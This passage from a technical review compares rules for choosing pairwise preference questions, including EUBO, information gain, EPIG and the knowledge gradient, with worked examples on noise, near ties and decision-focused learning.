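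MPES still differs from EUBO because it does not account for how much the options are worth. In the earlier example of people who like either strong or gentle vibrations, the mediocre pair and the excellent pair each score 1 bit under MPES, and the safe pair scores 0. MPES therefore avoids EUBO's mistake of choosing the safe pair when the learner cannot ask about the excellent patterns.

Ignoring utilities can also waste questions. Suppose the learner knows which two options are the best and that their utilities differ by 0.01, but not which is better. If the person makes no mistakes, MPES assigns this comparison an information gain of one bit, although recommending the wrong option would reduce utility by only 0.01.

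### Information about future answers

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose expected predictive information gain (EPIG) for learners that need accurate predictions. The user of the model first specifies a target population, meaning the cases on which the predictions matter. For comparisons, these cases are pairs. If y* is the answer to a question drawn at random from that population, then

EPIG(A, B) = E[I(y; y*)]

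The average is over the random target question. A pair scores highly if its answer would help the learner predict many of the target answers. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, EPIG is the negative of the expected prediction error after the new answer. The error is measured by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. EPIG is therefore a natural rule for a learner that will be judged by its predictions on held-out pairs.

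In classification experiments, choosing data with EPIG often led to better predictions than choosing it with BALD. The advantage was largest when much of the pool was irrelevant to the target population, but it remained when the two matched. EPIG depends on a well-chosen target population. If the target pairs contain only promising options, EPIG will do little to establish the order of the bad ones, much like a rule for finding the best option.

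### Information about a decision

Accurate predictions can be the wrong goal if someone will use the model to make a particular decision. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, study the choice between two Parkinson's drugs, levodopa and dopamine agonists. The drugs affect 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and clinicians compare pairs of outcome profiles to show how they weigh these outcomes. For each kind of patient, the goal is to estimate Ψ, the probability that a clinician would prefer the outcome with the agonist to the outcome with levodopa. The agonist is the better treatment if Ψ is above ½.

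Their rule scores a question by its information about Ψ, averaged over the patients to be treated. This score can be zero when EPIG is positive. Suppose a treatment always improves mobility by one point, but is equally likely to improve or worsen pain relief by one point. The learner asks whether the clinician prefers more pain relief, with mobility unchanged. The answer gives information about the utility function, so BALD is positive. It also helps predict the clinician's preference in each of the two cases, so EPIG is positive. But it raises the treatment's estimated utility in one case and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the average does not change and the information about Ψ is zero.

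Giordani and colleagues tested the rules with a simulated clinician and partly simulated patients. All the rules used the same preference model and the same 20 random starting questions. The table gives the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000.

| Difference between the treatments | Random questions | BALD | EPIG | Information about Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
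| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The targeted rule was clearly better when the treatments differed, although EPIG had nearly caught up by 150 comparisons. In the mild case, the models predicted held-out comparisons almost equally well, with BALD at most one percentage point less accurate than the other two rules from 80 comparisons onwards. A model can therefore score about as well as another on a general test and still be much worse for the decision that matters. The simulated clinician answered exactly as the preference model assumes, apart from the shape of the utility function, so the size of the advantage with real clinicians is unknown.

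### Guarantees for choosing one question at a time

Like EUBO, all these rules are greedy, meaning they choose each question as if it were the last. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) finds that greedy information gain is generally not optimal over several measurements, even in a simple linear model, though it is optimal under special conditions. Planning the whole sequence is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) gives a way to plan sequences of noise-free measurements, but the algorithm has to track more states when the outcomes depend on each other.

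The best-known guarantees for greedy methods come from *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010). An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected benefit of a question never rises as the learner collects more answers. If extra answers also never reduce the objective on average, a greedy learner achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benefit of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. Golovin and Krause also show that for some objectives that are not adaptive submodular, no efficient method has a useful guarantee, under standard assumptions about computation.

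This theory works well when answers are error-free. Each answer rules out some hypotheses about the user's preferences, and the total probability ruled out is adaptive submodular. The greedy method, called generalised binary search, asks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. If the least likely hypothesis has probability p, Golovin and Krause prove that the method needs on average at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions as the best strategy. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about 63, so the bound guarantees little for a session of 40 questions. Earlier proofs give bounds that grow with ln(1/p) instead of its square.

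When answers are noisy, information gain may not have diminishing returns. Suppose the learner is 99% sure that a person prefers strong vibrations, and asks a question that the person answers correctly 84% of the time. The answer provides 0.016 bits on average. If the person gives the unexpected answer, the learner's confidence falls to 95%, and a similar question would then provide 0.076 bits on average, almost five times as much as the first.

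Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, report an earlier result that greedy information gain is near-optimal for some noisy problems, those in which the answers are independent once the target is known. The usual preference model meets this condition when the target is f, because each answer then depends only on f and its own random error. The results concern targets with finitely many possible values, so they do not directly cover a Gaussian process.

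The condition generally fails for the best option or the best treatment, because knowing either leaves much of f unknown. Chen and colleagues give the example of a doctor who runs tests to choose a treatment. The test results depend on the patient's medical condition, which also determines the treatment. They explain that greedily maximizing information gain about the treatment can perform arbitrarily badly in such problems.

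For example, a new product A suits people who like either strong, fast vibrations or gentle, slow ones, and a new product B suits everyone else. All four combinations of strength and rhythm are equally common. The learner cannot yet ask about the products, only about strength or rhythm. Neither answer alone gives any information about which product is better for the person, but the two together determine it. A greedy learner will put off both questions as long as any other question offers some information.

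*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) avoids this problem by replacing information gain with another score. It links every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and chooses the question expected to cut the most links, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities. The example has four links between people who should get A and people who should get B. The question about strength cuts three of them, so the learner asks it, even though it provides no immediate information about the decision. The paper gives a bound with a single logarithm, based on the theory of adaptive submodularity. The revised version of Golovin and Krause's theory squares the logarithm, so the squared bound is safer to rely on.

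Cutting links requires error-free answers, because a noisy answer never rules out a hypothesis completely. Chen and colleagues extend the method to noisy answers by weakening the links instead of cutting them. They prove that the number of questions it needs is close to the fewest any method would need to meet a stricter accuracy target. Their theorem assumes that a question's error rate does not depend on the person's preferences. In the probit model, the error rate depends on the difference between the two options' utilities, so the theorem does not apply.

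## Why the two rules ask different questions

Comparisons give no absolute scale, so a question about two excellent vibrations can teach the learner just as much as a question about two unpleasant ones. In that case, information gain scores both pairs equally, while EUBO also counts how good the options are.

### Why quality drops out of information gain

Information gain depends only on m, v and σ. If the learner's expected utilities for both options in a pair go up by 5, their difference m stays the same, and so do v and σ, so the information gain does not change. EUBO goes up by 5, because adding 5 to two numbers adds 5 to the larger one.

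This result follows from two facts. First, the probability that the person picks A depends only on f(A) − f(B), so an answer can carry information about f only through that difference. Second, entropy weights a bit of information about a bad option the same as a bit about a good one. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses the first fact to turn an average over two utilities into a simpler average over their difference.

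Adding the same amount to every option's utility changes neither rule's choice. For example, adding 5 to the utilities of all 10,000 vibrations adds 5 to every EUBO score and leaves the ranking of the pairs unchanged. Wu and Gardner call the probit model "translation invariant" for this reason, and set the prior mean to zero. The rules choose differently only when one pair's utilities are higher than another's. The learner can find out which pair is higher from comparisons that link the pairs, such as A against C and B against D.

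### An example with four options

Suppose σ = 1 and the learner has independent Gaussian beliefs about four options. A has an expected utility of 2.0 and B of 1.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. C and D are unfamiliar and look poor, each with an expected utility of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

The last column of the table gives the exact knowledge gradient from Wu and Gardner's formula. Replacing C with D in the middle two rows changes nothing.

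| Pair | EUBO | Information gain (bits) | Gain in recommended utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.19 | 0.17 | 0.074 |
| A and C | 2.02 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| B and C | 1.82 | 0.17 | 0 |
| C and D | −0.15 | 0.56 | 0 |

EUBO asks about A and B. Information gain asks about C and D, and by a wide margin.

For A and B, m is 0.2 and v is 0.5. The learner gives A a 56% chance of winning the comparison, so the predicted entropy is 0.99 bits. Noise accounts for 0.82 bits, so the answer provides 0.17 bits of information. For C and D, m is 0 and v is 4.5. The predicted entropy is 1 bit, but the two utilities are probably far apart, so noise accounts for only 0.44 bits and the answer provides 0.56.

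Before asking anything, the learner would recommend A, which has an expected utility of 2.0. If it asks about A and B and the person prefers A, the expected utility of A rises to 2.14. If the person prefers B, the expected utility of B rises to 1.98 and A's falls to 1.82, so the learner switches to B. Averaged over the two answers, the recommended option's expected utility is 2.07. If the learner asks about C and D instead, the winner's expected utility rises from −1 to −0.23, still far below 2.0, so the learner recommends A whatever the person says.

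The question about B and C also cannot improve the recommendation, even though B is a good option. An unexpected win for C would raise it only to 1.33. If C unexpectedly beat A, however, A would fall to 1.73 and C would rise to 1.44, so the learner would recommend B, even though B was not in the question.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why such zeros are common. When there are finitely many actions worth considering, each is the best choice over a whole region of possible beliefs. An answer that shifts the learner's beliefs within one region doesn't change the action, so it has no value for that decision.

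EUBO overstates what asking about A and B will achieve. It scores the pair 2.19, the average utility of the truly better option, but a noisy answer sometimes points to the worse one. Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as a lower bound on the exact knowledge gradient when answers are noisy. Their own formula contradicts this here, because it gives 2.07 for the quantity they compare with EUBO, which is less than 2.19. EUBO still ranks the four kinds of pair sensibly.

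### Two final tasks, one kind of calculation

Both rules can be right because each suits a different final task. The statistician Morris DeGroot worked out the underlying idea in 1962. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues, 2022) uses it to derive both the knowledge gradient and information-based rules from one formula.

1. After the last answer, somebody takes a final action a. A loss function ℓ(f, a) measures how bad that action is if the person's true utilities are f.
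2. Whoever acts will choose the action with the lowest expected loss under the beliefs they then hold. *Action-BED* (2026) takes this from Bayesian decision theory, in which a rational agent plans on the assumption that it will act optimally later.
3. The lowest expected loss therefore measures how much the remaining uncertainty costs, apart from a term that no question can change:

   H(beliefs) = min over a of E[ℓ(f, a)]

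4. The value of a question is the expected fall in that loss:

   Value(A, B) = H(beliefs now) − E[H(beliefs after the answer)]

5. If only one question remains, the best one is the pair with the highest value. Which pair that is depends on the loss and on the actions available.

Suppose the final action is to recommend one option x, and the loss is −f(x). The lowest expected loss is then the negative of the highest expected utility, so the value of a question is the expected rise in the highest expected utility. This is called the knowledge gradient. EUBO picks the same question as the knowledge gradient when the person makes no mistakes.

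Suppose the final action is to report a probability distribution q over all the utility functions the person might have. Under log loss, the penalty is −log₂ q(f), where f is the person's true utility function, so the penalty is larger when the report gives f less probability. The best report is the learner's actual belief. If the learner is 80% sure of some fact, the average penalty is 0.72 bits for reporting 80%, 0.79 for reporting 90%, and 1.34 for reporting 99%. The expected penalty for reporting the actual belief is the entropy, so the value of a question, which is the expected reduction in this penalty, is its information gain. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) credits this link between log loss and information gain to Lindley (1956) and Bernardo (1979).

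In the example, the question about C and D cuts the expected log loss by 0.56 bits but does not improve the recommendation. The question about A and B cuts it by only 0.17 bits but improves the recommendation.

Other tasks give other rules, and Neiswanger and colleagues derive several for direct measurements. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds the case of squared error, where the best estimate is the mean and the remaining loss is the variance.

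| Final action | Loss | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend any option | Minus its utility | Knowledge gradient |
| Recommend an option already tried | Minus its utility | Expected improvement |
| Report a distribution over f | Log loss | Information gain about f |
| Report a distribution over which option is best | Log loss | Entropy search |
| Give one estimate of a quantity | Squared error | Expected fall in variance |

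Neiswanger and colleagues also consider a final action that consists of several guesses, of which only the best counts. With two guesses, the lowest expected loss is the negative of the highest EUBO of any pair, which matches Viappiani and Boutilier's result about shortlists.

The account shows that information gain is ideal for someone whose report on the whole of f will be scored by log loss. Few people who personalise a controller are in that position, so the account does not by itself justify using information gain. Anyone defending the rule has to argue that log loss resembles what the user needs, as it does in pure research. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes Lindley's description of experiments whose aim "is not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", and recommends decision theory when the experimenter prefers some outcomes to others. Vendrov and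 colleagues observe that often only a little of the information about a person's preferences is relevant to a recommendation.

Preparing for the wrong task can take many more tests than necessary. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* gives an extreme case with n equally likely hypotheses and n error-free tests, each of which detects one hypothesis. The experimenter needs to know only whether hypothesis n is true. One test settles that, but every test gives the same information about which hypothesis is true, so a learner that maximises this information may run the useful test last. It then needs about n/2 tests on average, which for 1,000 hypotheses is about 500 tests instead of one.

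Less contrived studies have found similar results. In *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning*, Huang, Bickford Smith and Rainforth (2026) derived rules from particular losses and found that these reduced the corresponding errors on classification and regression problems. They also compared squared error with a loss that punishes overestimates much more than underestimates, and found that data collected for one loss gave worse results under the other. In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) chose experiments to improve a decision in problems such as epidemic management and drug dosing. They found that a wider range of experiments was nearly optimal for the decision than information gain suggested, because much of what can be learned about the model does not affect the decision. Neither study used pairwise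 preference questions, but the argument does not depend on the type of data.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) unifies the rules differently. Its score multiplies an information gain by a coefficient and subtracts an expected regret. Pure information gain and expected improvement are special cases in which one of the two terms is missing. This is flexible, but someone has to choose the coefficient, which sets how much utility a bit of information is worth. In the argument from losses, the final task determines that value.

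Measuring a question's value in units of utility also lets the learner weigh that value against the cost of asking. To choose between running an expensive experiment and asking an expert to compare two designs, Haltia and colleagues divide each option's expected gain in utility by its cost and take the option with the larger ratio. A learner could use the same reasoning to decide when to stop asking. Somebody can judge whether a utility gain of 0.074 is worth 20 seconds of a person's time, but they cannot compare a gain of 0.56 bits with that time until they specify what the information will be used for.

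### If nobody knows the final use

Step 1 assumes the learner knows what the final action will be. A designer who collects preferences may not know who will use them, so information gain can look like the neutral choice.

Information gain is not neutral between decisions. As *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) points out, choosing a measure of uncertainty implicitly chooses a set of decisions that it suits. One question is better than another for every possible decision only if we could imitate the answer to the worse question by adding noise to the answer to the better one, without knowing f. David Blackwell identified this condition in the 1950s. A careful answer about A and B is better in this sense than a distracted answer about the same pair, but no amount of noise turns an answer about C and D into an answer about A and B, or the reverse.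 The question about C and D provides over three times as many bits, but it is the wrong question for somebody who can have any of the four options, though it would be the right one if A and B might become unavailable.

When the designer can list the plausible uses, Iqbal and Rainforth suggest two alternatives to a general measure of uncertainty. One is to choose the questions with the lowest average loss across the uses. The other is to choose those with the lowest worst-case loss, which doesn't require guessing how likely each use is.

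A simulation tested these ideas with 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and 24 noisy measurements. A decision maker then deployed one candidate or kept a default worth zero. The standard knowledge gradient assumed that the decision maker would deploy the candidate with the highest expected utility if that utility was above zero. The simulated decision maker was more cautious and required the expected utility to exceed zero by κ standard deviations. As κ rose, the standard knowledge gradient did increasingly worse than a version that accounted for this caution. Information gain and random measurement did worse than both.

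Iqbal and Rainforth then added a second decision maker, who had a different rule and could choose from a different subset of the candidates. A knowledge gradient that averaged the two decisions beat one designed for either alone, and the advantage was greatest when the decision makers shared few candidates. So uncertainty about the final use is a reason to consider several uses, but not necessarily to maximise information. Information gain is easier to defend when the possible uses are too many or too vague to list.

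The simulation also breaks step 2, because the cautious decision maker does not minimise the experimenter's expected loss. Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data can be harmful under such fixed rules. In the four-option example, consider a person who ignores the learner's recommendation after a comparison and keeps the winner. With no questions, they would accept A, worth 2.0 on average. After comparing C and D, they end up with an option worth −0.23. EUBO happens to suit this person well because it scores a pair by the better of the two options.

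### Looking only one question ahead

Step 5 treats the next question as the last, which is true for only one question in a session of 40. An answer that doesn't change which option looks best now may still help a later answer do so.

Suppose a familiar vibration has utility 0, and a new one has utility 1 with probability 10% and −1 otherwise. With σ = 1, the person picks the better one 84% of the time. If they prefer the new vibration once, its chance of being good rises to 37%. Its expected utility is then −0.26, so the learner still recommends the familiar one, and the knowledge gradient is zero. If they prefer the new vibration twice, with independent errors, its chance of being good rises to 76% and its expected utility to 0.52, so the learner switches. Asking two questions therefore raises the expected utility of the recommendation by 0.048, even though asking only one doesn't raise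 it.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) explain in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information for a decision need not have diminishing returns, because it can take several observations to justify a different action. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) warns of a similar problem in recommender systems.

A learner that used the exact knowledge gradient would have no reason to ask the first question about the new vibration. Information gain avoids this trap, scoring the question at 0.14 bits. EUBO avoids it too, but only because its score ignores the noise in the coming answer. It gives the comparison 0.1, as if one answer would settle which option is better.

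Information gain also has a theoretical advantage when the learner must fix a whole set of questions in advance. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has diminishing returns in this setting if the observations are independent given the unknown quantities. Answers are independent given f, so the 63% guarantee for greedy methods applies. However, the guarantee is only about the amount of information, and 63% of the possible information about f may include nothing that improves the recommendation.

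Greedily choosing the question that gives the most information about the decision leads back to the trap in the earlier example with questions about strength and rhythm. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* shows that with n hypotheses, a learner that chooses this way can need on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best plan.

Spreading questions more evenly, as information gain tends to do, can be the wrong response to these problems. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell study how to divide a limited number of measurements among several alternatives in order to choose the best. They show that when many alternatives look identical at the start, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally, because a little evidence about each may never be enough to change the choice.

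The objection also has little force in the four-option example. There is about a 4% chance that C or D is the best option, so questions about them could eventually matter. But learning the exact utilities of both would raise the expected utility of the learner's recommendation by only about 0.025, whereas learning those of A and B would raise it by 0.19. However many questions the learner asks about C and D, they would add little, at least if its beliefs are right.

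### If the model is wrong

Every value in the argument is an average over the learner's own beliefs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* stresses that an action can be optimal under those beliefs and still turn out badly, because its optimality doesn't depend on how well the beliefs match reality. Both rules have this limitation, but they are vulnerable to different errors.

Overestimating uncertainty inflates the estimated information gain. Suppose the correct standard deviation for C and D is 0.5, but the learner uses 1.5 because its kernel is badly tuned. With the correct value, the question about C and D would provide 0.17 bits, almost the same as the question about A and B. The error more than triples the C and D question's score, so the learner asks it and gets less than a third of the information it expected.

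Too little uncertainty is more dangerous for EUBO. With a standard deviation of 1.5, C has a 3% chance of being better than A, and EUBO will select questions about C once the learner has largely settled the order of A and B. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that chance is about 1 in 90,000. If the learner has wrongly settled on 0.5 and C is excellent, EUBO will almost never select the question that would reveal the mistake. A question comparing C and D would still score as high on information gain as one comparing A and B, because information gain doesn't depend on how poor the options look.

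Computational shortcuts can introduce the same errors. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2023 paper, estimates information gain by training several neural networks on the same answers and treating their disagreement as the learner's uncertainty. If the networks agree for the wrong reasons, informative questions will get low scores.

Changing how the learner updates its beliefs may reduce the damage from a wrong model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual Bayesian update with one designed to tolerate a wrong model, and computes information gain from the result. In its experiments, this version performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. The experiments tested only information gain, so they don't show whether EUBO would benefit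 as much.

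## Noisy answers and options that are hard to tell apart

EUBO's formula contains m and v but not σ, so a learner that uses it scores a near tie as if the person could always pick the better option. This rarely matters early in a session, when the two options in a question usually differ by several σ, but it matters later, once both options are near the estimated optimum. Near a smooth peak, utility falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so halving both distances cuts the utility difference to a quarter. If two vibrations differ by 0.1σ, the person picks the better one only 54% of the time, and the learner would have to repeat the question about 420 times for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability.

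### What a near tie is worth

Suppose A and B have the same expected utility and the same variance, and the learner will recommend one of them. Let v be the variance of the difference between their utilities. If the person never makes a mistake, asking which one they prefer raises the expected utility of the recommendation by about 0.4√v, and EUBO includes all of that gain. If the person's answers are noisy, with noise variance σ², Wu and Gardner's formula multiplies the gain by √(v / (v + σ²)). The table gives utilities in units of σ.

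| √v | Chance of picking the better option | Gain with perfect answers | Gain with noisy answers | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 59% | 0.12 | 0.034 | 0.039 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

When √v is well below σ, reducing √v tenfold cuts both the true gain and the information gain about a hundredfold, but it cuts EUBO's estimate of the true gain only tenfold.

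An inflated score does harm only if it changes which question the learner asks. For example, we can add an unfamiliar option C to the third row, with σ = 1. C's expected utility is 4.2 lower than A's, and its standard deviation is 3. C is probably worse than A, but if it is better, it is probably much better, and the person will notice. The EUBO estimate of the gain is 0.120 for comparing A with B and 0.111 for comparing A with C, so the learner asks about A and B, which are nearly tied. The true gains are 0.034 and 0.084, so comparing A with C would have been better.

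### A limit on the damage

Astudillo and colleagues prove a limit on how much logistic noise can cost. Write V with a subscript for the noise level, so that V₀ is the expected utility of the final recommendation after an error-free answer and V_λ is the same quantity after a noisy one. If A* and B* are the pair with the highest EUBO, then

V_λ(A*, B*) ≥ max V₀(A, B) − λC

The maximum is over all pairs, and C is about 0.28 for questions with two options.

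The constant comes from the largest average loss a person can incur by keeping the option they picked. If the two utilities differ by g, the person picks the worse option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(g/λ)) and loses g when they do. The average loss is small when g is tiny, because a mistake loses little, and when g is large, because mistakes are rare. It peaks at 0.28λ, when g is about 1.28λ and the person errs 22% of the time. The learner can always recommend the option the person picked, so V_λ(A, B) is at least EUBO(A, B) − 0.28λ for every pair. The bound follows because EUBO(A*, B*) equals the best error-free value. The same calculation for the probit model gives a maximum average loss of 0.17σ.

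The bound also limits how far EUBO's question can fall short of the best noisy question. The upper bound in the error-free proof holds no matter how the person answers, so no noisy question can be worth more than the best error-free one.

The bound is useful at the start of a session. If σ = 1 and the options are all unfamiliar, with independent utilities that each have a standard deviation of 1, the best question answered without error adds 0.56 to the recommendation's expected utility, and EUBO's question is guaranteed to add at least 0.39. In the near-tie example, the best error-free gain is 0.12, so the bound guarantees only a gain of at least −0.05. This is uninformative because an extra answer can never lower the expected utility of the best recommendation. The allowance for noise stays constant while the possible gains shrink, so the bound becomes too loose to be useful as near ties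 become common. It also applies to only one question and doesn't limit the total loss over 40 questions.

### The exact knowledge gradient

Wu and Gardner avoid the problem by computing the knowledge gradient with the noise left in. Researchers had thought this intractable, because a comparison turns Gaussian beliefs into skewed ones. It works because, in the probit model, "the person prefers A" is the same event as

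f(A) − f(B) + ε ≥ 0

where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ. For any option x, f(x) and the left-hand side of this inequality follow a joint normal distribution. Conditioning one normal variable on the sign of another gives an extended skew normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a known mean. Since a comparison has only two possible answers, averaging over the answers means adding two terms. A direct measurement can take any value, so the knowledge gradient for ordinary Bayesian optimisation generally has no such formula.

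The learner still has to find the best recommendation after each answer. Wu and Gardner search for four options at once (the two to compare and one to recommend after each possible answer) and then discard the recommendations. If each option has seven settings, the search covers 28 numbers instead of EUBO's 14. The result is exact only if the learner's beliefs are Gaussian.

Wu and Gardner tested the exact knowledge gradient on six standard functions with two to seven settings. Each run began with four comparisons per setting, spread evenly over the options, followed by 100 that the rule chose. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and tuned the noise so that simulated people made mistakes in either 10% or 30% of comparisons among the top 1% of options. At 10%, the exact knowledge gradient beat EUBO and the other rules on all but one function. Wu and Gardner report that it was also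 competitive at 30%, and that it outperformed nearly all the alternatives over the 100 questions.

This is good evidence that accounting for noise can help, although the comparison did not include information gain. But a version of expected improvement designed for direct measurements, which Wu and Gardner had not adapted to comparisons, was competitive with both EUBO and the knowledge gradient. A rule can evidently do well on these functions without handling comparisons properly.

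In a case study on the Levy function, a bumpy test function used here with two settings, both rules found the right region. EUBO then placed both options close together around the estimated maximum, while the knowledge gradient placed them on either side of it, so that the answer would show which way the utility slopes. After 50 questions, EUBO's gap to the true maximum was slightly smaller, at 0.0182 against 0.0191 for the knowledge gradient.

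The answers in this case study contained no errors, so comparing close neighbours was an efficient way to find the peak. The knowledge gradient nevertheless used σ = 1, and Wu and Gardner blame this for its excessive caution. With the correct σ of zero, EUBO's best pair would also have had the highest knowledge gradient. The case is therefore better evidence about the harm done by overestimating noise than about the merits of the two rules, and a difference of 0.0009 in one case study is tiny.

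### A modified EUBO for neural networks

Noise can also harm EUBO through the preference model. In *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025) replace the Gaussian process with eight small neural networks trained on the same answers. They study choices between designs with several measured qualities, and build in the assumption that more of any quality never makes a design worse. They measure the learner's uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions differ.

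Their modified EUBO treats the two utilities in a pair as independent. It uses the same formula as before, but drops the covariance from v:

v = Var[f(A)] + Var[f(B)]

In tests with noise (σ = 0.1), the modified rule beat ordinary EUBO in most cases. Without noise, ordinary EUBO was about as good and occasionally better. Wang and colleagues suggest that noisy answers lead the networks to learn false correlations between options, which the modified rule ignores. They kept ordinary EUBO for Gaussian processes, which they say do not have this problem.

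The change does not discount near ties and can raise their scores. Suppose the utilities of two nearly identical options each have a standard deviation of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.99. Ordinary EUBO adds 0.03 to their average utility for the chance to choose between them, while the modified rule adds 0.28. In these tests the learner could ask only about designs it had already measured, which limited the number of near-duplicates. With a continuous range of vibrations, the same change could fill a session with pairs that people can't tell apart.

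The choice of model may matter more than this adjustment. In one car-safety problem, Wang and colleagues set σ to 0.5 although the utilities spanned only about 0.6, so even a comparison of the best and worst designs would have given the wrong answer about 12% of the time. The Gaussian process did much worse at this noise level, while the networks still worked reasonably well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that more is never worse, which still holds when the answers are unreliable.

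### Questions that people can answer

Information gain discounts near ties without modification, because it subtracts the noise entropy. In the example with the long shot, it scores the near tie at 0.04 bits and the comparison between A and C at 0.31 bits, so it agrees with the exact knowledge gradient.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) argues that this subtraction also makes questions easier to answer, because the noise entropy measures how unsure the person is likely to be when answering. Suppose a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the person's favourite, and they prefer speeds closer to that favourite. Asking them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half at 5, and so does asking about 3 and 7. The second question is far easier, because hardly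 anyone could feel the difference between 4.9 and 5.1.

They compared information gain with volume removal, a popular rule that scores a question by how much of the probability spread over possible preferences the answer is expected to remove. Volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing, while information gain gives it the lowest. When the options are identical, each answer has a probability of ½ whatever the person wants, so either answer appears to remove half the probability, which is the most that any question with two options can achieve.

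In their user studies, 15 people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each sequence of questions mixed 15 from each rule in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart with these questions, and at the end they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned through information gain.

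These results show that ignoring people's uncertainty can produce bad questions, but they provide little evidence about EUBO, which Bıyık and colleagues did not test. Volume removal is also a weak baseline. With simulated people, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions.

Another remedy is to let people say that they cannot tell. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, add a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference. If d is the true difference in utility, then

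P(cannot tell) = Φ((γ − d) / σ) − Φ((−γ − d) / σ)

With γ = 0.5σ, people give this answer 38% of the time when the utilities are equal and 6% of the time when they differ by 2σ. The answer is informative because, unlike an arbitrary choice between A and B, it suggests that the utilities are close.

Erarslan and colleagues use this model in a rule that chooses questions to learn about the highest achievable utility. The rule avoids pairs that probably fall below the threshold or have an obvious winner. They report that it clearly beat EUBO once people could not tell the options apart in 10% to 20% of comparisons. Part of this advantage may come from needing fewer new samples rather than from the threshold. The method was designed for tasks such as food production, where making a sample is expensive, so it compares each new sample with the previous one. EUBO normally needs two new samples per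 question, which puts it at a disadvantage when samples count against the budget.

People may also struggle when options are too different. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, represent a person's ideal as a point among the options and assume that judgements of an option become noisier the further it is from that ideal. Their method constructs a question in three steps:

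1. It centres the pair on the current estimate of the ideal.
2. It separates the two options along the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.
3. It searches for the spacing that gives the most information.

Suppose the true ideal lies one unit from the centre, along the line between the two options, and the model's noise setting is 1. If the options are one unit either side of the centre, the person picks the one closer to the ideal 73% of the time. If they are 0.1 or 10 units either side, the person picks it 57% of the time. The best spacing is therefore moderate, and it shrinks as the estimate improves.

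In tests, the method learned more accurately than a competing way of constructing questions when answers were noisy, and about equally well when they were nearly error-free. On a dataset of preferences between Reddit summaries, a version restricted to existing pairs predicted one randomly chosen user's preferences about as well as scoring every available pair, and took much less time. Nadagouda and colleagues did not measure whether people found the questions easier. Their model is also optimistic about near ties, because its predicted error rate stays the same even if all the distances shrink a thousandfold. This implies that people can distinguish ever finer variations near their ideal, which is hard to reconcile with a just-noticeable difference. If such a threshold exists, a method that keeps narrowing the spacing between options will eventually ask questions that nobody can answer.

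### Misjudged noise, fatigue and drift

Both rules work less well if the learner underestimates σ, because it then treats mistaken answers as strong evidence. Suppose the learner estimates that A is better than B by 2, with a variance of 0.5, and the person picks B by mistake. If the learner uses the correct σ of 1, the estimated lead falls to 1.16. If it uses 0.25, the lead falls to about 0.02.

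A wrong σ affects information gain a second time, because σ also appears in its score. A near tie with √v = 0.3 provides 0.04 bits when σ is 1, but a learner that assumes σ is 0.25 calculates a gain of 0.34 bits and may ask about that pair repeatedly. A wrong σ has no such direct effect on EUBO's score, which ignores the noise in the next answer. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of how people answer.

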